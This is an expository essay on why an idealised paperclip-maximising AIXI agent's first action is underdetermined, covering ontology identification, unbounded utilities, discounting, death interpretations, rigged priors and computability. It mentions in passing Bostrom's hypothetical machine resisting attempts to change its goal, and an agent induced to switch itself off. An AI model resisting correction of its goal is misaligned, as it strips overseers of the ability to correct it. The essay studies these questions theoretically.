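Mennen's formula has a place for the glider count, but someone still has to write the function that goes there. If a program stores the grid as a table of cells, the function can search the table for gliders. But the function also has to give the right count for programs that store the same grid in a compressed form, or that predict the agent's observations without representing individual cells.

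Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* sets a similar problem in the physical world. Diamond is much easier to define precisely than a paperclip because it is made of carbon atoms, each bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, which is the diamond equivalent of clip-seconds. No one knows how to specify such an agent, even with unlimited computing power.

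Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides the difficulty in two. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how a particular program represents them. In an extreme case, a program might predict the agent's observations by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation works out what the agent will see next. To count the diamonds, the utility function would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would work only if the civilisation had thought about diamonds.

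One could avoid this by allowing only programs that represent the world in a known format. Arbital describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them around 1900. Counting diamonds is easy in such a universe. But when the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that it lives in a world of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world outside the computer, and it is hard to say what it would do to achieve this.

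With a finite horizon and bounded utilities, AIXI-atomic could still have a definite first action. If its definition of diamond were mistaken, that action would be just as definite, but it would be the first action of an agent with a different goal.

A person with a goal about carbon atoms who learned that the atoms have nuclei would keep the goal and update its definition. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) looked for a way to make an agent do the same. An agent's ontology here is the set of things and states it uses to describe its world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may no longer be well defined.

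His method applies to worlds with a finite number of states. It looks for two mappings, one from the old model to the new one and one back. The agent should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back, and get nearly the same prediction as it would have without translating. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match closely.

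He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best mapping from ten runs of a simple search program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. It split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old middle cells.

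The result is less tidy if the goal involves one of those middle cells. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the third cell of four. With the same mapping, standing in the fourth cell of the new corridor is worth 1 and standing in the middle is worth about 0.5, the equivalent of half a paperclip.

de Blanc suggested that designers could translate the utility function into every ontology the agent might adopt before they switch it on, so that it is complete from the start. That is what a definite first action requires. He called his own method ad hoc, though, and said that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Arbital goes further and states that there is no candidate formula at all for carrying a goal over to a new ontology. That is too strong, given de Blanc's corridor, but nobody has shown that his method would work for AIXI's programs.

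A commenter on the exchange between Heinisch and Mennen raised another problem, which would remain even if someone could recognise a paperclip in any program. Mennen's proposal works if the agent is outside a computable world and only cares about what happens in it. But if the world is at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's hypotheses is a full simulation of the world. The agent then applies its utility function only to approximations of the world. It selected these because they predict its observations well, but they may still predict the number of paperclips badly.

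For example, suppose the factory seals its clips in crates that nobody ever opens. A program that simulates only the outsides of the crates predicts everything the agent will see, and is shorter than one that also simulates the clips. If programs like that get most of the weight in the agent's beliefs, a perfect clip counter finds almost no clips in the crates, and the agent has little reason to fill them. It would take a separate argument to show that an approximation good enough for predicting observations is also good enough for counting clips.

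### Which number of paperclips?

Even if the agent could recognise every paperclip in every program, its designers would still have to decide what to add up. In the following example, the three obvious choices lead to three different first actions.

The agent has a factory for four steps, and its first action determines how the factory runs for all of them. RUSH makes ten clips per step from cheap wire, but each clip falls apart after one step. STEADY makes five durable clips per step. RETOOL makes nothing for two steps and then twelve durable clips in each of the last two. A clip-step is one clip existing for one step.

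| First action | Clips made | Clips existing at the end | Clip-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSH | **40** | 10 | 40 |
| STEADY | 20 | 20 | **50** |
| RETOOL | 24 | **24** | 36 |

STEADY's first five clips exist for four steps, the next five for three, and so on, so it gets 5 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 50 clip-steps. RETOOL makes more clips than STEADY, but later, so it gets only 12 × (2 + 1) = 36.

Three agents that anyone would call paperclip maximisers therefore start with different actions. The one that counts clips made starts with RUSH, the one that counts the clips existing at the end starts with RETOOL, and the one that counts clip-steps starts with STEADY.

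The number of clip-steps also depends on when the counting stops. Suppose the durable clips continue to exist after the factory closes. Each extra step then adds 20 clip-steps to STEADY's total and 24 to RETOOL's. STEADY still leads by 110 to 108 after three extra steps, but RETOOL leads by 132 to 130 after four. An agent that followed Arbital's definition would keep counting for the lifetime of the universe, so it would start with RETOOL if it expected its clips to last that long.

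## Does the expected number of paperclips always have a value, and is there always a best plan?

For an agent that counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe, the expected number can be infinite whatever the agent does. Even if every plan has a finite value, there may be no best plan. Neither problem arose in the small factories above, which ran for a few steps and could make only a few clips. But AIXI's prior covers every computable world, including worlds with enormous numbers of clips.

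### Worlds with too many paperclips

Suppose a program of 1,000 bits describes a world in which the agent's next action produces $m^m$ paperclips, for some number $m$ written at the end of the program. Writing $m = 1{,}000$ takes about ten more bits, so AIXI gives this world a weight of about $2^{-1010}$, or $10^{-304}$. But the world contains $1{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{3000}$ clips, so it adds about $10^{2696}$ to the expected number. Larger values of $m$ add even more, so the total has no limit.

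A prior that penalised long programs more heavily could deal with this example. Peter de Blanc proved that no computable penalty deals with all of them. The theorem that de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* is about an agent that sends one input to an unknown world and gets back a whole number, such as a number of clips. It has three conditions:

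1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable world that fits what it has seen so far.
2. There is a computable rule that takes the program for any such world and returns a positive number no greater than the world's probability. In AIXI, $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is such a number.
3. The size of the agent's utility has no upper limit, and it never falls below some computable function that also has no upper limit.

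A plain clip count meets the third condition, because a machine can read the number and there is no largest number.

The proof starts with a list of all programs. Let $B(j)$ be the largest output among the first $j$ programs, ignoring those that never finish. $B$ exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of $j$. If it exceeded some computable function $f$ at only finitely many values, then $f$ plus some constant $c$ would be at least as large as $B$ everywhere. But one could then write a program that finds its own position $k$ on the list and outputs $f(k) + c + 1$. $B(k)$ would be at least that large, which contradicts $B(k)$ being at most $f(k) + c$.

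Each record-setting program can be converted into a world that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers at least as many clips as the program's output. The conversion is mechanical, so by condition 2 there is a computable function $c(j)$ that is at least as large as 1 divided by the world's probability. $B(j)$ exceeds $c(j)$ for infinitely many $j$, and for each of these the world's probability times its number of clips is at least 1. The sum for the expected number of clips therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it has no finite value.

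The trouble arises even without an endless future, since the agent in this version acts only once and every world yields a finite number of clips. A second paper, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and judge whole sequences of observations. The expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or infinite, however much the agent has already observed. A running clip count also meets the conditions of this extended result, because once a thousand clips have been recorded, later events can't bring the total below a thousand.

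The number of clips is never negative, so for a paperclip maximiser the sum is infinite rather than undefined. PRESS and BUILD both score infinity. A tie-breaking rule could still choose between them, but the goal would not influence the choice.

One reader of the 2007 paper proposed a counterexample. Hypothesis number $i$ has probability $3/4^i$ and gives a utility of at most $2^i$. Utility then has no upper limit, but its expected value is at most

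$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots\right) = 3.$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the reader had chosen which hypotheses to include, and the theorem requires all the computable ones that fit the data. Finite data can't rule out a world that matches hypothesis 4 on every input tried so far and differs on the next. The reader conceded this when a commenter pointed it out.

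Another commenter thought people oversell the theorem, because it depends so heavily on condition 2. A prior that divided each world's probability by its number of clips would give a finite sum. But it would violate condition 2, because some of the programs meant to calculate the number of clips never finish, and no general method identifies them in advance.

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a single threat causes the same problem. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. With a paperclip maximiser, the stranger might instead promise 3↑↑↑3 clips in exchange for its wire. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it. A short program can specify this number, so a prior based on program length can't make the promise improbable enough to ignore. De Blanc's agent doesn't need to meet a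 stranger, because its prior already contains worlds in which such rewards follow from each of its actions. If its designers left out all programs above a certain length, the sum would be finite, but the few worlds with the largest numbers would dominate it. The first action could then change each time they raised the limit by one bit.

### Would it help to count clips the agent never sees?

De Blanc's theorems cover utility functions that depend on what the agent observes. He noted that they don't apply to other kinds, such as Mennen's function, which counts the clips in each program. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* sketches an argument that these run into the same problem. The argument uses a program that has all the agent's past observations written into it and creates $m$↑↑↑$m$ copies of a long, happy life. Specifying $m$ takes only about $\log_2 m$ bits,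 so the program's weight falls in proportion to $1/m$, while the number of lives grows far faster than $m$. The program could make paperclips instead of lives.

This affects even an agent with a short horizon. Standard AIXI with a fixed lifetime avoids the problem because it has only finitely many possible histories, so its total reward has a maximum. But if the utility function counts unseen clips, each history is compatible with infinitely many programs, and there is no limit to the number of clips those programs contain. Heinisch's formula for converting such a utility function into a function of histories would then give every history an infinite score.

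Paul Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) makes it look unlikely that the agent could rank its options without calculating an average. Suppose the agent has a lottery ticket that gives it no clips with probability 1/2, one clip with probability 1/4, three clips with probability 1/8, nine with probability 1/16, and so on. Someone offers to replace every outcome with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. The agent would rather have an even chance of three clips than one clip for certain, and an even chance of nine than three for certain. Getting nothing also improves, because it becomes an even chance of one clip. The agent should therefore accept.

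But the new ticket pays one clip with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, nine with probability 1/16, and nothing the rest of the time. It is the same ticket, so the agent would have to prefer the ticket to itself. To avoid this, it has to give up either its unlimited desire for clips or the principle that improving every prize improves the ticket. Some commenters suggested considering only gambles with finitely many outcomes, but an agent with AIXI's prior can't do this because its every action is a gamble over infinitely many worlds.

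### Always better to wait

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which every plan has a value between 0 and 1, but none is best. The agent gets a reward only the first time it acts, and the reward for first acting in step $t$ is $1 - 1/t$. Acting immediately earns nothing, acting in step 2 earns 0.5, and acting in step 100 earns 0.99. Whichever step the agent picks, the next one would be better, but if it never acts, it gets nothing.

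The first action in this example is still clear. The agent should wait, because acting immediately earns nothing and waiting leaves it able to earn nearly 1. But the same reasoning applies at every later step. An agent that always keeps its best prospects open will wait for ever, so a definite first action doesn't have to be part of a best plan.

The continuity condition rules this out. It requires that, for any endless history, the utilities of all histories that share its first $n$ steps approach its own utility as $n$ grows. The example violates this condition because waiting for ever is worth 0, but however large $n$ is, some histories that start with $n$ steps of waiting are worth almost 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many possible signals. Under those conditions the utility function also has an upper limit,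 so de Blanc's theorem does not apply to it.

The factory with a reliable BUILD button can fail in the same way if it has no horizon. Suppose each step's clips count for a fraction $g$ of the previous step's. If the agent doubles its presses $n$ times and then presses for ever, it makes $2^n$ clips per step, starting after a delay of $n$ steps. The plan is worth

$$2^n \left(g^n + g^{n+1} + g^{n+2} + \cdots\right) = \frac{(2g)^n}{1-g}.$$

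| Doublings before pressing for ever | $g = 0.4$ | $g = 0.5$ | $g = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2 | 15.5 |
| Never stops doubling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $g$ is below 1/2, the delay loses more than the extra presses gain, so the agent should press first and keep pressing. If $g$ is exactly 1/2, all plans that eventually settle into pressing for ever are equally good. If the agent breaks ties by dictionary order, it builds first. If it reapplies that rule at every step, it builds for ever and never makes a clip.

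If $g$ is above 1/2, building once more before pressing for ever always raises the value. Plans that mix the two buttons make matters worse. At $g = 0.9$, an agent that alternates BUILD and PRESS makes twice as many clips with each press as with the one before, and two steps of discounting reduce their weight to 0.81 of what it was. Each press therefore adds 1.62 times as much as the last, and the total is infinite. But alternating PRESS and BUILD, starting with PRESS, is also worth infinity, so the comparison no longer favours either first action. (For $g$ closer to 1/2, the agent can get the same result by pressing less often.)

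Hutter suggested a way to choose a first action when the horizon is infinite. If there are finitely many actions, at least one must be the agent's choice for arbitrarily long finite horizons, and the agent takes one that is. In the undiscounted factory, this gives BUILD, which is the best first action for every horizon of three steps or more. The method always produces a first action, but Hutter found that following it can be disastrous.

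In a passage headed "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter describes an agent that can earn $l$ days of holiday by working for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row, and that gets reward only from holidays. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and then take 100 off. With a longer life it should work for longer first, and with an endless life it works for ever and never gets a holiday.

He also considered maximising the average reward per step over an endless future, but this doesn't help choose the first action. In a factory with one press that can't be expanded, the agent could take any first action, press for ever after, and still achieve the highest average, because one wasted step doesn't change it.

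### When a hypothesis stops making predictions

Another ambiguity is whether a hypothesis that stops making predictions represents the agent's death or its ignorance of what comes next. After some histories, the probabilities such a hypothesis gives to the possible next observations add up to less than 1. AIXI can't simply exclude these hypotheses, because no algorithm can identify all the programs that will stop.

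Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They prove that an agent that maximises reward treats it exactly like a chance of entering a state where the reward is always 0. Subtracting the same amount from every other reward can therefore reverse the agent's choice of first action, although it would have no effect if no probability were missing.

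Suppose PRESS makes a clip 90% of the time and OFF ends the agent's history for certain. If each clip scores 1, pressing has an expected score of 0.9 per step and OFF scores 0, so the agent presses. Suppose the designer instead scores failures, with −1 for every step without a clip. This lowers the reward for every step by 1, so pressing has an expected score of −0.1 per step. OFF still scores 0, so the agent switches itself off. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety device, but warn that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

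If the missing probability means ignorance instead, an agent that is pessimistic about what it doesn't know assumes the worst continuation that is possible.

The earlier example in which the agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 2 separates the two interpretations. If missing probability means death, the agent starts with 1, as before. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because no reward in this world is lower. Always choosing 2 then earns the same 1 as the safe plan, plus a bonus of 1 in each step that the predictions survive. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a 50% chance of surviving each step, the bonus has an expected value of

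$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

so the plan is worth 4/3, and the agent starts with 2.

For a paperclip maximiser that gets one reward for each new clip, the two interpretations usually agree. A step can always produce no clips, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 for ever, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the values are equal whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. But they point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. One alternative is to ignore the hypotheses that have stopped and scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, always choosing 2 would then be worth 2, and the agent would again start with 2.

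The choice of interpretation matters less as the agent gets older. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls towards zero, even in a dangerous world, because it only collects evidence of having survived. It has no such evidence when it chooses its first action.

### What the repairs cost

Designers can ensure that the expected value is finite and that a best plan exists by changing the goal. The usual changes are to bound the utility function, discount the future or give the agent a finite lifetime. The general objection is that the result is no longer the agent that Arbital defined, which values every clip-second equally. Christiano calls rejecting unbounded utilities "by far the easiest way out", but doubts that people are free to reject them, because they are a statement about preferences. Yudkowsky's line "The utility function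 is not up for grabs", quoted by a commenter on Christiano's post, puts this more bluntly.

That objection is serious if the utility function is supposed to describe what a person already values. It is weaker for an imaginary machine, whose goal is whatever its inventor says it is. But the inventor then has to choose a repair, and that choice can change the machine's first action.

Suppose the utility of $n$ clips is $n/(n+K)$, where $K$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Utility always rises with more clips but never reaches 1. In the first factory example, the agent chose between 100 clips for certain and a 30% chance of 1,000, and it took the gamble. With $K = 100$, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.5 and the gamble about 0.27, so the agent takes the 100 clips. It gambles only if $K$ is above 350, and the idea of a paperclip maximiser doesn't determine $K$.

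A bound also makes the agent extremely cautious once it has a lot to lose. With $K = 1{,}000$, it would prefer a million clips for certain to a gamble with a 99.9% chance of any number of clips, no matter how many, and a 0.1% chance of none. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory timid if it allows this. They argue that any theory of how to value gambles must be timid, be reckless enough to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something vastly better, or violate transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A bound also guarantees only that every plan has a finite expected value, not that there is a best plan. The agent with rewards of $1 - 1/t$ had no best plan, even though its rewards never exceed 1.

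Discounting is meant to keep the total finite and to make the agent prefer earlier rewards, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Time Consistent Discounting*. It succeeds if there is a limit to how many clips can count in one step, and geometric discounting then also makes the utility function continuous, so there is a best plan. Without that limit, discounting fails even in the factory with the doubling presses, and de Blanc's theorem still applies because a world might deliver any number of clips in the first step.

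Discounting makes the agent give very little weight to the distant future. If $g$ is 0.99, a clip made 1,000 steps from now counts for about 1/23,000 as much as a clip made today. Hutter complained that every discount brings in an arbitrary time scale, here about 100 steps. Some discount functions also lead the agent to abandon its plans later, so its first action may begin a plan that it will never finish. If the discount represents a real chance at each step that the factory will be destroyed, the goal hasn't changed, but the agent has to be certain that the danger will never go away.

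If standard AIXI has a finite lifetime and counts only clips that can be recorded in its finitely many possible histories, the expected number of clips is finite and there is a best plan. The time limit doesn't change the value of clips made up to the last step, but clips made later are worth nothing. With a million steps, the agent in the reliable factory builds for at least the first 999,998 and is indifferent to whether the factory burns down after the last.

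De Blanc also mentioned giving the agent fewer hypotheses, which changes its beliefs rather than its goal. Physics may limit how much matter the agent can reach, and so how many paperclips it can make, but an agent with AIXI's prior gives some probability to this physics being wrong. To remove the problem, its designers would have to set that probability to exactly zero, and then no evidence could convince the agent that more paperclips were possible.

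## How much does the first action depend on the beliefs the agent starts with?

Even when a best plan exists, the agent's first action depends heavily on its prior, because the agent has no evidence yet. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, although supporters call the prior objective. For any action the agent could send, there is a universal machine that makes that action the only best first action.

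### How program length becomes belief

AIXI halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The probability it gives to a series of observations is therefore the chance that a program written by fair coin tosses would print them on the chosen universal Turing machine, given the agent's actions.

What counts as a short program depends on the machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with Python, in which a two-line program prints zeros for ever, while printing ten zeros and then switching to ones takes six lines. An agent that measured simplicity by the length of Python programs would therefore expect another zero after seeing ten. But someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic command and endless zeros take a long program. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", a pun on Nelson Goodman's word "grue". An emerald is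 grue if it is green and has already been observed, or is blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue.

### Why forecasts recover and first actions don't

Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it first reads a compiler, which translates them. If the compiler is $c$ bits long, each program needs at most $c$ extra bits, so its weight falls by a factor of at most $2^c$. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how theorists therefore customarily treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

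This works well for an agent that only forecasts the next bit of a sequence. If some program generates the sequence, the total number of wrong forecasts is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. That length might be 500 bits on one machine and 700 on another. The limit is higher on the second machine, but on either machine the mistakes eventually stop, even if the sequence goes on for ever.

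Even if the total number of mistakes is limited, the first action may be one of them. Young notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that a poor choice of machine can also make the limit arbitrarily high. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that its guarantees for trained predictors can weaken exponentially with the length of the compiler. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter warned that forecasts can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, and the sequence before the first action is empty.

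In the three-step factory, a small change in the agent's starting beliefs can change its first action. The agent builds first if it thinks BUILD is more likely than not to work. Suppose its only two hypotheses are that BUILD always works and that it never does. If the program for the first hypothesis is one bit shorter than the program for the second, the agent gives the first a probability of 2/3 and builds. On a machine where that program is one bit longer, the probability is 1/3 and the agent presses. If translating between two machines takes a 10-bit compiler in each direction, switching machines could change the odds by a factor of about a million, which could turn a 0.1% chance that BUILD works into 99.9%.

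A forecaster also has the advantage of seeing the next bit whatever it guessed, so it learns from every mistake. An agent that presses sees what pressing does and may learn nothing about BUILD. Leike and Hutter (2015) used this difference in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show that the reassurance about forecasts does not extend to AIXI's actions.

### Two ways to rig a prior

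Both constructions assume finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and discounting that keeps the total reward finite. A paperclip maximiser could meet the condition on rewards by dividing the number of clips made in each step by a fixed maximum. Both constructions produce universal priors, which give every computable world a positive probability.

The *indifference prior* also requires a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Its machine uses the first $m$ bits of every program to set what the agent's two buttons do, one bit per step. A 0 leaves the buttons as they are, and a 1 swaps their effects. All patterns of bits have equal weight, so each button is equally likely to have either effect. The agent can't learn the pattern, because each bit is independent of the others.

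In the three-step factory with a reliable BUILD, the eight possible plans make 3, 2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 4 and 0 clips. With random wiring, every plan is expected to make the average of these, 2.375 clips. All policies are therefore equally good, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines the first action.

The *dogmatic prior* instead makes one chosen action better than all the others. An online discussion of the paper illustrates this with two possible worlds, Heaven and Hell. In both, the agent earns a small reward of 0.01 each time it outputs 0. The first time it outputs 1, it gets the maximum reward of 1 for ever in Heaven and nothing for ever in Hell. If the prior makes Hell more than 100 times as likely as Heaven, the agent keeps outputting 0, even if it is in Heaven.

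One commenter objected that an agent with this prior would quickly discover that it was in neither world, because the real world wouldn't give it a reward of 0.01 for every 0. The commenter proposed a better Hell, for an agent that says only "I am stupid". If the agent ever says anything else, it gets no reward from then on. Until then, this Hell produces exactly the observations and rewards that a standard universal prior predicts, so the agent's experience never gives it evidence against being in Hell.

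Leike and Hutter's theorem has the same structure. It applies to any policy that a computer could follow, such as always waiting, and any small positive number $\varepsilon$. For each such choice, there is a universal prior under which the policy's next action is the only best one, provided that the agent has followed the policy so far and that the value of continuing with it under an ordinary universal prior is more than $\varepsilon$. These values run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of receiving the maximum reward for ever.

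The proof adds to the ordinary prior an environment in which leaving the policy leads to hell, and gives it $1/\varepsilon$ times as much weight as everything else. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that it is in this environment. Leaving has value 0 there and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.0099. Staying has the same value whether or not the hell is real, and by assumption that value is more than 0.01, so the agent stays. While it stays, the added environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the agent remains just as sure of the hell. It leaves only if the expected value of staying becomes very low.

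Before the first action, the agent hasn't departed from any policy. Every policy also has some positive value under an ordinary universal prior, because some worlds give reward whatever the agent does. A small enough $\varepsilon$ can therefore make any action the only best first action. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that any policy, even one that no computer could follow, can be the only best one from the first step to the last.

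*AIXIjs* (2017) reports a test of a dogmatic prior in a working program. The agent started in the corner of a grid, nearly certain that the squares next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the entire run, although the grid contained no traps.

### Can a first action be bad whatever the prior?

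In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy meets this standard if the set of worlds includes all those that AIXI considers, so it can't replace the prior as a way to choose the first action. For example, a policy that starts with BUILD can't be at least as good in every world as one that starts with PRESS, because one of the worlds gives the maximum reward for ever to an agent that starts with PRESS and nothing to any other. A policy of switching off at once is Pareto optimal for the same reason.

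Another standard, Legg-Hutter intelligence, averages a policy's results over all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But a test with a different universal prior could put 99.9% of the weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to hell (reward 0 forever) and every other first action leads to heaven (reward 1 forever). AIXI would score at most 0.001 on that test, while any agent that starts with a different action would score at least 0.999.

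Hutter had written that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hutter supervised, concludes that AIXI is only a "relative" theory of intelligence, because its recommendations depend on the prior.

### Would a sensible machine help?

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines behind these priors are unnatural. The machine for the indifference prior has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the theorem fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. Some participants in the online discussion expected any ordinary programming language to avoid the problem, but they had no proof.

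They may well be right that an ordinary language wouldn't make an agent wait for ever in fear of hell. But that only rules out extreme cases. In the factory, a one-bit difference in either direction decides whether the first action is PRESS or BUILD, and two ordinary languages can easily differ by that much.

Identifying a single natural machine would settle the choice of prior, and so help determine the first action. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he wanted does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short compilers to and from some reference machine. This requires choosing the reference machine, and it may not exclude dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter estimate that a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The compiler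 in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, $\varepsilon$ and the policy, and "always wait" is a very short policy.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets. Young proves that any such average is itself the prior of some universal machine, and that every universal machine's prior is such an average.

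A third reply is that evidence corrects bad priors, but evidence gathered after the start comes too late to affect the first action. Later correction is not guaranteed either. Neth explains that forecasts based on different machines converge as data accumulates, but that computable approximations to them do not always converge. AIXI also learns the value of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids. Genewein and colleagues point out that it explores only when it expects the information to be useful.

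Designers could make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike proves that such an agent's performance approaches the best possible in the long run, but this guarantee doesn't cover any finite number of steps, and exploring may lead the agent into a trap it can't leave. Thompson sampling would also make the first action random. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that BUILD works, it builds first 40% of the time, whereas a paperclip maximiser with the same beliefs always presses.

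### Starting with a library

In stories about paperclip maximisers, the agent already knows a great deal. Bostrom's 2003 machine resists attempts to change its goal, so it must know that someone might try. An agent with an empty history doesn't know that people exist. If it is at a text terminal, it has never seen what typing O or P does, so any reason it has to prefer one comes from its machine and its utility function. In the discussion of *failures of an embodied aixi*, one participant expected that an AIXI variant able to rewrite its own code would replace itself with something useless, because it would start without a good model of what such changes do. The participant thought any agent without detailed information about its environment would have this problem.

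Designers can give the agent background knowledge by placing it before the agent's observations or, as Hutter's 2007 paper suggests, by putting it on an extra input tape. With the extra tape, a hypothesis counts as simple if it has a short description given that knowledge. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) says that forecasts that take all of our scientific knowledge into account depend less on which "reasonable" machine is chosen.

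The factory example can show how far data narrows the choice. Suppose each attempt at BUILD succeeds with some fixed but unknown probability. With three steps, the agent still builds first if it thinks the first attempt has a better than even chance of success. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ trials. Suppose one agent uses this rule, and a second, pessimistic agent uses it as if it had already seen eight failures.

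| Log before the start | Laplace's rule | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50, a tie | 0.10, PRESS |
| 70 successes in 100 trials | 0.70, BUILD | 0.65, BUILD |
| 52 successes in 100 trials | 0.52, BUILD | 0.48, PRESS |
| 5,200 successes in 10,000 trials | 0.52, BUILD | 0.52, BUILD |

A hundred trials are enough to make the two agents agree when the answer is fairly clear, but they need many more when it is close.

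Young describes updating an average over machines on a body of data as equivalent to switching to a machine better suited to that data, and compares this to training a language model. An agent that has read a library therefore behaves like one with an empty history and a different prior.

However, no amount of data rules out every bad prior. For example, the factory might work exactly as it does in the log until the agent's first action, after which touching any button wrecks it. This hypothesis, a version of grue, fits the log perfectly, and specifying the moment of the change takes only about 20 bits even if the log is a million steps long. Only the preference for simpler worlds counts against it, and which worlds are simpler depends on the machine.

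One participant in the online discussion suggested that operators could override the agent's controls during training and make it try many different actions. Another replied that the agent's prior might favour a world exactly like ours except that blowing up the sun makes wonderful things happen, a possibility operators can't test during training.

With a reasonable machine, a good library would leave the agent in little doubt that steel wire makes paperclips and that suppliers sell it. But if two plans, such as writing to a supplier and writing to a bank, were almost equally good, its first action could still depend on the machine.

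## Could any computer work out the first action?

A paperclip maximiser can have exactly one correct first action that no general method will find, even when its designers have settled every part of the specification. At best, a program can display a guess that eventually stops changing, and this works reliably only if the agent will accept an action slightly worse than the best.

In one sense, computing the first action is trivial. If the agent can only choose between PRESS and BUILD, one program prints PRESS, another prints BUILD, and one of them is right. Leike and Hutter (2015) address a similar problem in *On the Computability of AIXI*. An agent with a fixed lifetime has only finitely many policies, so some program simply contains the best one as a list. They therefore ask for a program that takes the lifetime as input. For the first action, the useful question is whether one program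 could take any complete specification and return the right action.

### Three rungs of a ladder

Logicians rank problems by how close a computer can get to solving them. The lowest rank contains the *computable* problems, for which some program always finishes with the right answer. Finding a best first move in chess is computable, however long it takes.

The next rung contains *limit computable* problems, for which a program's guess eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has. An example is whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. But a computer can display "no", run the program, and change the display to "yes" if it stops. The display changes at most once and ends up right, but nobody knows whether a "no" is final.

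A harder problem is whether a program will print infinitely many 1s. A computer could display "yes" whenever a new 1 appears and "no" during long pauses, but if the pauses keep getting longer, the display will switch back and forth for ever. Every other rule an ordinary computer could follow also fails to settle on the right answer for some program. This problem is only on the third rung, and there are infinitely many rungs above it.

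No program can work out what AIXI does after every history, whichever universal machine AIXI uses. Suppose one could. It could then be used to write a second program, for a world that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI's prior gives this world some positive weight, say one in a million. In this world AIXI would receive no reward and gradually learn to expect none, until it valued its own plan at less than a millionth of the maximum. But departing from the plan would be worth at least a millionth of the maximum, so AIXI would depart from it, and the first program would be wrong about what AIXI does.

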